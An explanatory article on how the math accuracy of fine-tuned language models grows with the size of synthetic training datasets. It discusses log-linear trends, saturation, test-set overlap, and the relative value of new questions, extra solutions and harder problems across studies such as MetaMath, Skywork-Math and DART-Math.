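# How math accuracy grows with synthetic fine-tuning data, and whether it saturates

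## Synthetic math problems, fine-tuning and the log-linear claim

A large language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on smaller collections chosen for a purpose. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the collection consists of example problems with written solutions. From 2023 on, researchers increasingly used one model, the teacher, to write the problems, the solutions or both, and fine-tuned another model, the student, on the result. Such synthetic data are cheap enough to produce that a dataset can grow from thousands of problems to millions. This raises the question of how much accuracy improves with each enlargement, and whether it eventually saturates, meaning that further data bring little or no gain.

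### Learning from worked solutions

Suppose a problem asks how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. A step-by-step solution, called a chain of thought, might read: "An hour has 60 minutes, so she earns 12 / 60 = $0.20 a minute. For 50 minutes she earns 50 × 0.20 = $10." SFT joins the problem and solution into one text and adjusts the student's weights so that each token of the solution becomes more probable given everything before it. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and training usually lasts a few epochs. Researchers then give the student new problems and check only the final answers in its solutions. Accuracy, also called pass@1, is the share of problems it gets right in one attempt.

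The babysitting problem comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It has about 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In their tests, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 reached 20.6% accuracy when fine-tuned on solutions that showed the steps, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the final answer.

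MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one of the easier ones, the task is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. There are seven, one all-yellow pair and six pairs of two different colors. The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%.

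### Two ways to enlarge a dataset

Together the two benchmarks have only about 15,000 training problems. Cobbe and colleagues guessed that even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times GSM8K's training data to solve 80% of the benchmark, or some 750,000 problems with careful solutions. Paying people to write them is slow and expensive. The questions are the hard part, because a good student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day but will struggle to invent hundreds that differ in interesting ways.

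Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *MuggleMath*, call the two ways to expand the training data query augmentation and response augmentation. Query augmentation produces new questions, usually by altering existing ones, called seed problems. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to change the numbers, bring in fractions or percentages, combine concepts, add a condition, or make the problem more complex. For instance, the babysitter might get a 20% raise after the first half hour, which changes the answer to $10.80. Five variants of each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems make 37,365 new questions, of which about 30,000 remained after those with malformed solutions were removed.

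Response augmentation adds new solutions to existing questions. The babysitter's pay, for example, can also be computed as 12 × 50 / 60, or as 50/60 of an hour times $12, and a student model trained on several such solutions sees more than one way to reason about the same problem. The usual technique is rejection sampling, which draws many solutions from a model and keeps those whose final answer is correct. This check takes little compute, but it ignores errors in the reasoning. One machine-written solution to the babysitting problem passes because it reaches the correct answer of $10, even though it describes the 20 cents as her pay per *hour* rather than per minute before multiplying by 50 minutes.

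New questions come without a known answer to check solutions against, so the accuracy of the solutions depends on the teacher. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for having GPT-4 write most of them. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt without a strong teacher, in which a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B (a small open model from Meta) invented questions to fit solutions it had already produced. Adding these to GSM8K made the student worse than training on GSM8K alone, because some of the solutions contained errors and some of the questions did not match their solutions.

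### The first log-linear curve

In the same study, Yuan and colleagues were the first to describe the trend that later work on synthetic data took up, but they measured it only on human-written data. They fine-tuned each of seven LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the GSM8K training set, or about 230 to 7,473 problems. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the data doubled, and they judged this relation stable from 1/8 of the data upward. Better base models gained less per doubling.

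We can check both claims against the scores. The last column shows the average gain per doubling over the three doublings from 1/8 of the set to the full set.

| Base model | 1/8 of the data | 1/4 | 1/2 | All | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17.9 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 21.8 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 19.5 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 43.0 | 7.8 |
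| LLaMA2-13B | 33.4 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 39.3 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.0 | 50.4 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 57.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 |

"Log-linear" is a fair but loose description of the trend. LLaMA-7B gained 4.8, 8.2 and 5.0 points from the last three doublings of the data. Some of that variation is noise, since with 1,319 test problems chance alone moves a score by about a point. The pattern breaks down below 1/8 of the data, where LLaMA2-70B rises from 27.4% to 52.8% between 1/32 and 1/16. Yuan and colleagues read the trend off a plot and say they did not fit any scaling laws.

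The claim that better models gain less from more fine-tuning data holds from 13 billion parameters up, but not among the three weakest models, where the slope rises as the models improve. With eight worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, LLaMA2-70B already scored 56.8%, so fine-tuning on the whole training set added only 6.4 points, compared with 24.9 for LLaMA-7B. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had learned more of the reasoning in pretraining, so they had less left to learn from the examples.

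The way they chose training length probably flattens the slopes a little. For each reduced dataset, they trained both for three epochs and for proportionally more, and reported the better test result, but they used only one setting for the full dataset. If every run had used three epochs, LLaMA-7B would start from 16.5% and gain 6.5 points per doubling of the data instead of 6.0.

In the GPT-3 experiments of 2021, Cobbe and colleagues also varied the amount of GSM8K data, but they thought the results did not look log-linear. They guessed that raising accuracy from about 34% to 80% would take at least a hundred times more data. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so their guess implies a gain of 7 points or fewer per doubling. Li and colleagues found similar slopes with synthetic questions, from 5.3 to 7.4 points per doubling for three of the smaller LLaMA models, which led to the hope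 that machine-written problems might be nearly as good as human ones.

### The formula and why it must fail

As an equation the trend is

accuracy = a + b·log₂(D)

where D is the number of training examples and b is the gain in percentage points per doubling. The constant a fixes the height of the line and has no useful meaning of its own. (Some papers use the natural logarithm. Their coefficient times 0.69 gives points per doubling, so that a fitted 10.7 becomes 7.4.)

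Under the formula, accuracy rises steadily on a logarithmic axis, but each equal gain requires many more problems than the last. For example, a student that scores 40% after training on one million problems and gains 5 points per doubling would need ten doublings to reach 90%. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, that is about a billion problems. The first 5-point gain would require one million additional problems, and the last would require about half a billion.

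Two more doublings, to about four billion problems, would bring the score to 100%, and a third would bring it to 105%. The line reaches zero at about 3,900 problems and is negative below that. Li and colleagues note that their law cannot hold for every dataset size, because test accuracy is bounded. In practice the ceiling is a little under 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors.

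A curve that rises between a floor and a ceiling typically looks like a stretched S when plotted against the logarithm of the data, and its middle can be almost straight. For example, suppose a logistic curve (the standard S-shape) climbs 5 points per doubling of the data at its midpoint of 50%. Between 30% and 70%, it stays within half a point of a straight line while the data grow about 350-fold, and a test as noisy as GSM8K could not distinguish the two. At 90%, however, the curve gains only 1.8 points per doubling. Going from 40% to 90% takes thirteen doublings, or some eight billion problems, whereas a straight line would take ten doublings. A straight stretch in the middle of the range is therefore weak evidence about what happens at higher accuracy.

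Accuracy may therefore level off near the top of the scale even while the model is still learning from the data, because few test problems are left for it to get wrong. This cannot explain the results for LLaMA2-70B, which gained little per doubling of the data while still failing more than a third of the test. Formulas that include a minimum error are meant to distinguish the two cases.

Extrapolating from the start of an S-shaped curve is just as misleading as extrapolating from its middle. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed a log-linear trend in model *size*, extrapolated from scores of around 5%, and concluded that 40% on MATH would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Models with a few tens of billions of parameters now score above 95%. Training methods changed a great deal in between, so these results don't lie on a single curve, but the example is still a reason not to extend a trend very far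 past its data.

### Where this fine-tuning sits today

SFT on synthetic solutions is now usually an early stage of a longer process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented case, the open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Training began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. About 753,000 of these are math examples from a single source, with long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each problem appears about 16 times with different solutions, so there are about 47,000 distinct questions. SFT was followed by preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes its own attempts and receives a reward for those that pass a check.

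For the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT alone gave 95.6% on MATH, and the later stages added 0.6 points. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, the later stages raised accuracy from 66.2% to 78.1%. Ettinger and colleagues also report that further SFT on solutions by a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their tuned model worse, which they take as a sign that learning from imitation was approaching saturation. The result is suggestive, but it covers only one teacher and one student already trained on two million examples, and it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the amount of data. The same solutions did help when they were paired with worse ones for preference tuning.

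Newer recipes still put SFT before RL, but add further stages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses SFT followed by RL for both models. For the larger one, NVIDIA then trained several specialists from the RL model and distilled their skills into a single student model. Math may need little of that later work. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model that became its reasoning specialist was already so strong in math, code and science after SFT that the next round of RL concentrated on fields like the humanities. The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and RL twice, with the second SFT round built from the RL model's own best outputs. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a round of SFT after RL raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 87.4% to about 90.4%, but lowered the score on ArXivMath, another math benchmark, by about 3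 points.

All this affects how useful an SFT curve is to someone who wants a good final model. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model on datasets of increasing size, up to 2.2 million examples, and then ran RL on two of the resulting models. The one trained on more SFT data led by 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME before RL and by 1.6 points after it.

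## Accuracy as one synthetic dataset grows

The most direct way to look for saturation is to make one large synthetic dataset, draw samples of increasing size from it, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The teacher, the method of generating problems and the number of epochs stay the same, so in principle only the amount of data changes. In 2024, researchers published several curves of accuracy against sample size from experiments like this, and most were still rising at the largest size. But they rose at very different rates, and it's not always clear how much of the gain came from improved mathematical ability.

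### Making the problems

Most of these datasets start from the training problems of GSM8K, MATH or both, but they differ in how closely the new problems resemble those seeds. The problems in MetaMath, which Yu and colleagues released in 2023, are the most similar. Its 395,000 examples include reworded seed problems, new solutions to the original problems, and backward problems, where the solver is given the answer and has to find one of the original numbers. The babysitting problem might become "She earns $X an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. If she earns $10, what is X?"

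*Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Xwin-Math models and is by a different team from MuggleMath. The Xwin-Math team shows GPT-4 Turbo a seed problem and asks for a completely new one. GPT-4 Turbo then tries to solve the new problem and corrects it where necessary. In one case, it wrote a problem about an orchard with 80 apple trees and "4 less than a third as many" cherry trees, then changed the 80 to 81 because 80 is not divisible by three.

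*MathScale* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates new problems mostly from the concepts in seed problems, rather than from the text of those problems. GPT-3.5 first lists the topics and skills needed for about 20,000 seed problems from several sources. *MathScale* then links these concepts when they occur in the same problem, takes random walks through the resulting graph, and asks GPT-3.5 to write a problem that combines the concepts along each walk. This produced two million problems.

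A third approach, ScaleQuest, generates questions without a seed problem in the prompt. In *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the GSM8K and MATH training questions, without solutions. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, these models write a question. Further training on pairs of original and improved questions made their output harder and more often solvable. Filtering kept about one million of two million questions, which a small math model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, then solved. The process cost an estimated $681 in rented computing, while generating the same amount of text with GPT-4 would have cost about $24,900.

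*Skywork-Math* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combines MetaMath's techniques, those of Li and colleagues, and a third method that rewrites a problem up to five times to make it more complex. GPT-4 generated most of the 2.5 million examples. The seed problems include the MATH training set and problems from other benchmarks, but none from GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about half of the solutions contain errors, because the version of GPT-4 they used solved only about half of MATH.

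The largest of these datasets, from *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2024), contains 14 million question-solution pairs generated with the open model Llama 3.1 405B. It has only about 600,000 different questions, with an average of about 23 solutions each. To check the solutions to new questions, Toshniwal and colleagues generated 32 solutions per question and treated the most common answer as correct.

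### How fast accuracy rises

Li and colleagues report the clearest results over the widest range of dataset sizes. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.9% with 940 synthetic problems to 49.5% with 7,500 and 82.6% with 960,000. Each doubling of the data added an average of 7.9 points up to 7,500 problems and 4.7 points beyond that. On MATH, accuracy rose from 3.9% with 940 problems to 7.9% with 7,500 and 40.6% with 480,000, so the average gain per doubling increased from 1.3 points to 5.5.

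Neither slope is constant, although Li and colleagues call this nearly perfect scaling. An S-shaped curve would bend in the same directions, since GSM8K accuracy started in the steep lower middle of the curve and moved toward the top, while MATH accuracy started near the bottom. That may fully explain the MATH results. They tested MATH on only 500 problems, so 3.9% is about 20 correct answers and the early slope is imprecise. The S-shape doesn't fully explain the GSM8K results, because a logistic curve through the first two scores would have reached about 92% at 960,000 problems, nine points above the actual result. Gains on GSM8K therefore shrank faster than an S-shaped curve alone would suggest, though they were still far from zero.

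For MathScale, Tang and colleagues report "nearly logarithmic growth" on ten benchmarks, again with LLaMA-2 7B. Scores from their smaller experiments allow a rough check. The average over the ten benchmarks was 11.5% with 5,000 examples, 14.5% with 25,000 and 37.5% with the full two million. That is a gain of 1.3 points per doubling up to 25,000 examples and 3.6 points per doubling after that, though the comparison is not exact because the full set also includes human-written training problems. As with MATH, accuracy started low and the gain per doubling later increased.

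Dataset size is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different datasets. Tang and colleagues ran the same tests on a model fine-tuned on two million MathScale problems and one fine-tuned on MetaMath's 395,000. The two models scored almost the same on GSM8K (66.3% and 66.2%), but the MathScale model led on MATH by 31.1% to 20.6%.

The table lists the final scores and, where there are enough numbers, the slope on MATH.

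| Dataset | Examples | Main teacher | Student | GSM8K | MATH | Points per doubling on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 395,000 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 7B | 66.5 | 19.8 | – |
| Xwin-Math | 960,000 (GSM8K), 480,000 (MATH) | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-2 7B | 82.6 | 40.6 | 5.5 (from 7,500) |
| MathScale | 2 million | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 7B | 66.3 | 31.1 | – |
| Skywork-Math | 2.5 million | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 7B | 72.9 | 47.7 | 5.9 (60,000 to 2.16 million) |
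| ScaleQuest | 1 million | Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math-7B | 89.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 (from 400,000) |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7 | 67.8 | at most 3.3 (from 1 million) |

Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of program for extracting and checking answers can change a MATH score by up to five points, so small differences between rows mean little.

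The low slope for ScaleQuest probably has more to do with the student and teacher than with the questions. Qwen2-Math-7B had already been pretrained on a lot of math, and its 73.4% matched its teacher's 73.1%. Mistral-7B, a general-purpose student, gained 3.7 points per doubling, rising from 58.0% with a 400,000-example mix from the same question generators to 62.9% with the full million. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen2-Math-7B still improved on olympiad problems, from 36.2% to 38.5%, while its GSM8K score fell from 90.6% to 89.7%. Whether a dataset looks saturated can therefore depend on the benchmark.

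Toshniwal and colleagues trained on one, two, five and 14 million examples and saw "no signs of saturation". But the gains were modest. With one million examples, their model already beat a rival that scores 55.2% on MATH, so the next 3.8 doublings of the data added less than 12.6 points. They drew the smaller samples to represent every question as equally as possible, so the one-million sample must already have contained most of the 600,000 questions. Gains beyond one million examples therefore mainly reflect more solutions per question.

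### A plateau at two million?

Zeng and colleagues describe scaling as "far from being saturated", but they also report that returns began to plateau as the dataset grew toward 2.1 million examples. They therefore added a second stage of training on 0.4 million hard problems derived from the top two difficulty levels of MATH.

Their own scores show little sign of an overall plateau. LLaMA-2 7B reached 15.2% on MATH with 60,000 examples, 29.4% with 360,000, 37.8% with one million, 40.5% with 1.5 million and 45.6% with 2.16 million. If anything, the gain per doubling of the data was larger in the last step than in the earlier ones. Over the whole range, Mistral-7B gained 4.1 points per doubling, and DeepSeekMath-7B, which had seen 120 billion tokens of math-related text in pretraining, gained 1.7. Accuracy did flatten on the easiest problems, Level 1 of MATH, where Mistral moved only from 80.6%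 to 80.8% between 1.0 and 2.1 million examples, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 82.8%.

The hard problems then added 2.1 points for LLaMA-2, 2.1 for Mistral and 1.2 for DeepSeekMath. If each model's earlier trend had continued, the same increase in ordinary data would have added about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 points. The hard problems therefore added roughly one point more than ordinary ones would have, a difference not much larger than the noise on a test of 5,000 problems. These results don't show that ordinary problems had stopped improving accuracy, or that hard ones restored its growth.

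### Long reasoning traces

The solutions in all these datasets are short by current standards. Since 2025 the usual teachers have been reasoning models, whose solutions run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and checks. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2025) describes OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million such solutions by QwQ-32B, of which 850,000 are for math. The math questions come from OpenMathInstruct-2, filtered to favor those that draw long responses, and QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions to each.

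Fine-tuning on the full set raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, a competition that the researchers held out while designing the dataset. In their plot, accuracy rises as the dataset grows from about a thousand examples to a million. On the 500-problem version of MATH, the full set raised accuracy from 70.8% to 90.0%. That leaves little room for further growth, so a harder test is now needed to see any trend.

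A small gain from a single doubling of the data is weak evidence of saturation. In one of their side experiments, going from 31,600 to 63,200 math examples raised the average on three math benchmarks only from 64.8% to 65.6%, which is within the noise. The final model averages 84.2% on the same benchmarks. It also had a different teacher and some code and science data, so not all of the difference comes from scale, but accuracy had clearly not saturated at 63,200 examples.

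### More data also means more training

The 2024 studies train for a fixed number of epochs, usually three. Three passes through 7,500 problems show the student 22,500 examples, and three passes through 960,000 show it 2.9 million. The larger run therefore uses 128 times as much training compute, apart from differences in solution length, and part of the gain could come from the extra training steps. (For a 70-billion-parameter student, Li and colleagues' largest run took 1,900 hours of H100 GPU time.)

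One way to control for compute is to train longer on the smaller dataset. When Yuan and colleagues did this with GSM8K, LLaMA-7B's slope fell only slightly. That suggests new problems matter more than repetition, but the test covers only an eightfold range. To match Li and colleagues' largest run, a model would have to go through the 7,500 problems 384 times and would probably memorize them, so I would not expect compute alone to explain the long curves. Compute matters more when comparing neighboring sizes, such as one and two million, where an extra epoch or two might produce some of the same gain.

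### Overlap with the test set

A more serious worry is that the seed problems come from the same source as the test. The training and test sets of MATH are similar, so a teacher that writes hundreds of variants of each training problem may eventually write something very close to a test problem. Accuracy would then rise with dataset size partly because larger datasets contain more near-copies of test problems.

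Zeng and colleagues had removed examples that shared a string of 30 words with a test problem, which left 2.16 million. They then lowered the limit to ten words, which removed another 60,000, and trained all three students again. They also trained on the 60,000 removed examples alone, and on a random 60,000 for comparison. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Student | All 2.16 million | Without the 60,000 | Only the 60,000 | Random 60,000 |
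|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 45.56 | 37.54 | 10.76 | 15.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.10 | 40.78 | 22.32 | 27.84 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.64 | 36.68 | 40.64 | 39.86 |

LLaMA-2's accuracy fell eight points when 3% of the data was removed, compared with the drop of about a quarter of a point expected from its own trend. This left it no better than a model trained on a million randomly chosen examples. Mistral scored almost four points lower than it had with a million randomly chosen examples.

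Zeng and colleagues conclude that the ten-word filter is too strict. It catches stock phrases like "Let x and y be nonzero real numbers such that", which can open two different problems, so it removes whole types of question. They point out that LLaMA-2 and Mistral do worse when trained on only the removed examples than on 60,000 random ones, which would be surprising if the removed examples leaked test content.

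Another possible explanation is that many of the 60,000 were near-copies of test problems. Their poor results alone don't rule this out, because a weak student model may need broad training before it can benefit from near-copies. DeepSeekMath, the strongest of the three at that size, did slightly better on the removed examples than on random ones, though the difference is within the noise. It is also unclear whether the seeds included test problems. Zeng and colleagues say they used only training sets, but they list the benchmark AGIEval as a source, and Tang and colleagues' inventory shows no training problems for any of AGIEval's math parts.

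Neither explanation accounts for DeepSeekMath's 36.68% with 2.1 million examples, which is lower than its score with either set of 60,000. This suggests that something else may have differed between the runs. A better test would score the overlapping test problems separately. Leakage would concentrate the accuracy loss in those problems, while missing question types would spread it more widely.

Evidence from the other datasets is mixed. Ding and colleagues found that 7.2% of MATH test problems share a 13-word string with ScaleQuest, and 7.8% share one with MetaMath. Some of these matches are surely stock phrasing. But string matching misses paraphrases, so Toshniwal and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B compare each new question with the five most similar test problems. They removed about 50,000 of 569,000 questions, or nearly 9%, even though the teacher model had based the questions on training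 problems. Accuracy still kept rising with more data after the removal, which is good evidence that this kind of leakage is not the only source of growth.

Li and colleagues checked for leaked test problems by comparing their student model's average loss (a measure of how badly it predicts each token) on GSM8K test problems and on fresh variants of them. The loss was 0.52 on the test problems and 0.50 on the variants, so the test solutions were not suspiciously predictable. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a few percent of leaked problems would hardly change the average.

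### Exams from elsewhere

The results can also be checked on tests whose problems were not used as seeds for the synthetic data. Skywork-Math used no GSM8K problems, yet LLaMA-2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.1% with 360,000 examples to 66.9% with 1.5 million, or 7.2 points per doubling. Tang and colleagues used 30 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam of June 2023, which they considered too recent to be in the training data of their teacher or student model. The MathScale model solved nine and the MetaMath model solved five. The sample is tiny, but the two models ranked in the same order on MATH.

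Li and colleagues tested on a Hungarian high-school exam with 33 problems, graded by hand. Their 70-billion-parameter student model scored 51% after training on 120,000 MATH-style problems and 59% after 480,000, so more data helped here too, by about four points per doubling. When trained on 480,000 GSM8K-style problems instead, it scored only 22%. An even mix of the two, also totaling 480,000 problems, gave 65%, close to GPT-4's 68%.

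## What has to grow: questions, answers or difficulty

A curve of accuracy against dataset size counts every example equally. But a dataset can double because it has twice as many questions or because each question has twice as many solutions, and the added examples can be harder, easier or more often wrong than the existing ones. To separate these effects, researchers keep the number of examples or the source material fixed and change one property of the data at a time.

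### New questions or new solutions

Toshniwal and colleagues ran the most direct test while designing OpenMathInstruct-2. They built four training sets of 256,000 question-solution pairs each, using 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,500 MATH training problems. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested it on 1,000 other training problems they had set aside. Accuracy was 10.5 points higher with 6,500 questions than with 1,000, or 3.9 points per doubling, even though the number of solutions per question fell from 256 to about 39. At this fixed dataset size, adding questions evidently helped much more than adding solutions per question.

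An earlier experiment with rejection sampling suggests why. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K and sampled up to 100 new solutions to every training problem from each model. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one for each distinct list of equations. For the babysitting problem, a solution that computes 12 / 60 and then 50 × 0.20 is distinct from one that computes 12 × 50 and then 600 / 60, but rewording either one does not make a new solution.

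LLaMA-7B produced 53 correct solutions per problem in 100 draws, but this gave only about five distinct solutions, including the human one. The number of distinct solutions was 2.2 after 12 draws, 2.9 after 25, 3.9 after 50 and 5.25 after 100, so each doubling of the draws added only about a third more. The gains in accuracy also shrank as the number of draws grew. For three of the four models tested, keeping all the duplicates gave slightly worse results and made training take much longer.

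The table compares the value of a distinct solution with that of a new question. The last column repeats the slopes for human-written GSM8K problems.

| Student | GSM8K, human solutions only | GSM8K, after 100 draws | Distinct solutions per question | Points per doubling of distinct solutions | Points per doubling of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 5.25 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
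| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 5.19 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 5.26 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 5.29 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 2.78 | −0.1 | 5.1 |

For the four smaller models, doubling the number of distinct solutions improved accuracy 33% to 40% as much as doubling the number of questions. LLaMA-33B gained nothing from the additional solutions. It solved the training problems 89 times out of 100, but nearly always in the same way, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training set.

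Solutions from different models overlap less than solutions sampled from one model. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the output of the four smaller models, they had 12.8 distinct solutions per question, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. LLaMA2-13B, the strongest of the four, rose only from 54.8% to 55.4%, so LLaMA-7B may owe much of its gain to the better models' solutions. Adding LLaMA-33B's solutions to the pool made almost no difference.

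Some new questions improve accuracy more than others. Ding and colleagues had one model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, answer four sets of questions, and fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on each set. Accuracy on MATH was 53.7% with the questions from Orca-Math, 53.8% with those from MetaMath, 65.9% with those from NuminaMath (many of them from real exams and competitions) and 66.6% with those from ScaleQuest. The published sets range from 200,000 examples for Orca-Math to a million for ScaleQuest, so quantity may explain part of the 13-point gap between those two. But DeepSeekMath-7B gained only 1.7 points per doubling of the data on Skywork-Math, and at that rate five times as much data would add about four points.

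The effect of question variety is less clear. In another test, Ding and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and compared two question generators, one that leaned toward simple everyday problems and one that leaned toward harder, more theoretical ones. Mistral-7B scored 52.2% and 56.1% on MATH when trained on each generator's questions alone, and 58.0% when trained on a mixture. Zeng and colleagues instead varied the seed problems, using 360,000 examples to compare seeds from MATH alone with a broader selection from several sources. They report that the broader selection "substantially enhances" mathematical reasoning, but it raised GSM8K scores by 1.2 to 1.7 points and had no consistent effect on MATH, where one student model gained 1.2 points and the other two lost 0.1 and 0.3.

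### Getting more out of the same source

If new questions matter most, the next problem is how many a teacher model can write before they become repetitive. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, using a deliberately small set of 2,000 web documents about mathematics. They generated up to 300,000 questions with each of four methods, had a strong math model answer them, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the results.

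Two of the methods began with about 6,500 questions that a model had extracted from the documents. One rephrased them, as MetaMath did. The other asked for variations suited to different personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The remaining two methods worked from concepts. In one, a model listed the topics and key ideas in a document, picked a random combination, and wrote a question that used them, with the document as a reference. The other took its combinations from a graph of concepts across all the documents, similar to MathScale's, and supplied the two documents that best matched each combination.

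Accuracy with rephrasing and personas had leveled off by 300,000 questions, while both concept methods were still improving at 150 questions per document. This is one of the clearest cases of saturation in the literature, and it is due to how the questions were written, since the student model and source documents were the same throughout. The comparison somewhat favors the concept methods, which could use everything in the documents, while rephrasing and personas could use only the extracted questions.

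The method of generating questions matters less when source material is plentiful. Qin and colleagues generated over two million questions per method from about 520,000 documents, with no more than five questions from each document. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 46.8% on MATH with questions taken from or directly inspired by the documents, 49.9% with questions based on concepts from single documents, and 49.1% with questions based on concepts from several. A 1-billion-parameter student scored 28.5%, 27.2% and 30.1%, in the same order.

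### Harder problems

Ordinary rejection sampling draws the same number of solutions for every question, which fills the dataset with easy questions. If a teacher solves one problem 90% of the time and another 2%, 20 draws for each will give about 18 correct solutions to the first and probably none to the second.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in the MetaMath data that came from rejection sampling on MATH. Of the hardest training problems (Level 5), 51.1% had no new solution. Level 5 is the largest group in the MATH training set, but it accounted for only 10.5% of the sampled solutions.

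Their remedy starts by measuring difficulty. The teacher, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, attempts each problem many times, and the share of wrong answers is the problem's *fail rate*. They then set a target number of correct solutions for each problem in one of two ways:

- **Uniform** gives every problem the same target, 40 correct solutions.
- **Prop2Diff** makes the target proportional to the fail rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.

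The teacher keeps drawing solutions to a problem until it has the target number of correct ones or reaches a cap on attempts. Under Prop2Diff, a problem with a fail rate of 25% needs about 48 correct solutions, which takes about 64 draws, while one with a fail rate of 95% needs about 182, which takes about 3,650 draws. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million solutions, using 160 days of A100 GPU time, to make two datasets of just under 600,000 examples each.

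They compared these with an ordinary rejection-sampled dataset of the same size, from the same teacher and the same GSM8K and MATH questions.

| Student | MATH, ordinary | MATH, Uniform | MATH, Prop2Diff | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, Uniform | GSM8K, Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
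| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.6 |

Llama3-8B gained 6.9 points on MATH with Prop2Diff and 5.6 with Uniform, so most of the benefit comes from no longer neglecting hard problems, and only a little from favoring them. Prop2Diff slightly lowered GSM8K accuracy for all four students. Each drop is close to the noise, but a small loss would make sense, since easy problems make up less of the data.

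Hard problems also seem to need more examples. In small datasets, guaranteeing one synthetic solution for every easy problem raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points, but guaranteeing one for every hard problem did little to raise MATH accuracy.

DeepSeekMath-7B passed 50% on MATH with a few thousand examples and gained only about three more points as the data grew to nearly a million, while Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gained over 20 points. Tong and colleagues suspect that DeepSeekMath's pretraining had already covered most of what could be learned from the GSM8K and MATH questions, so the questions were limiting further gains. The teacher model may also have limited the gains, since it scores only 52.4% on MATH itself.

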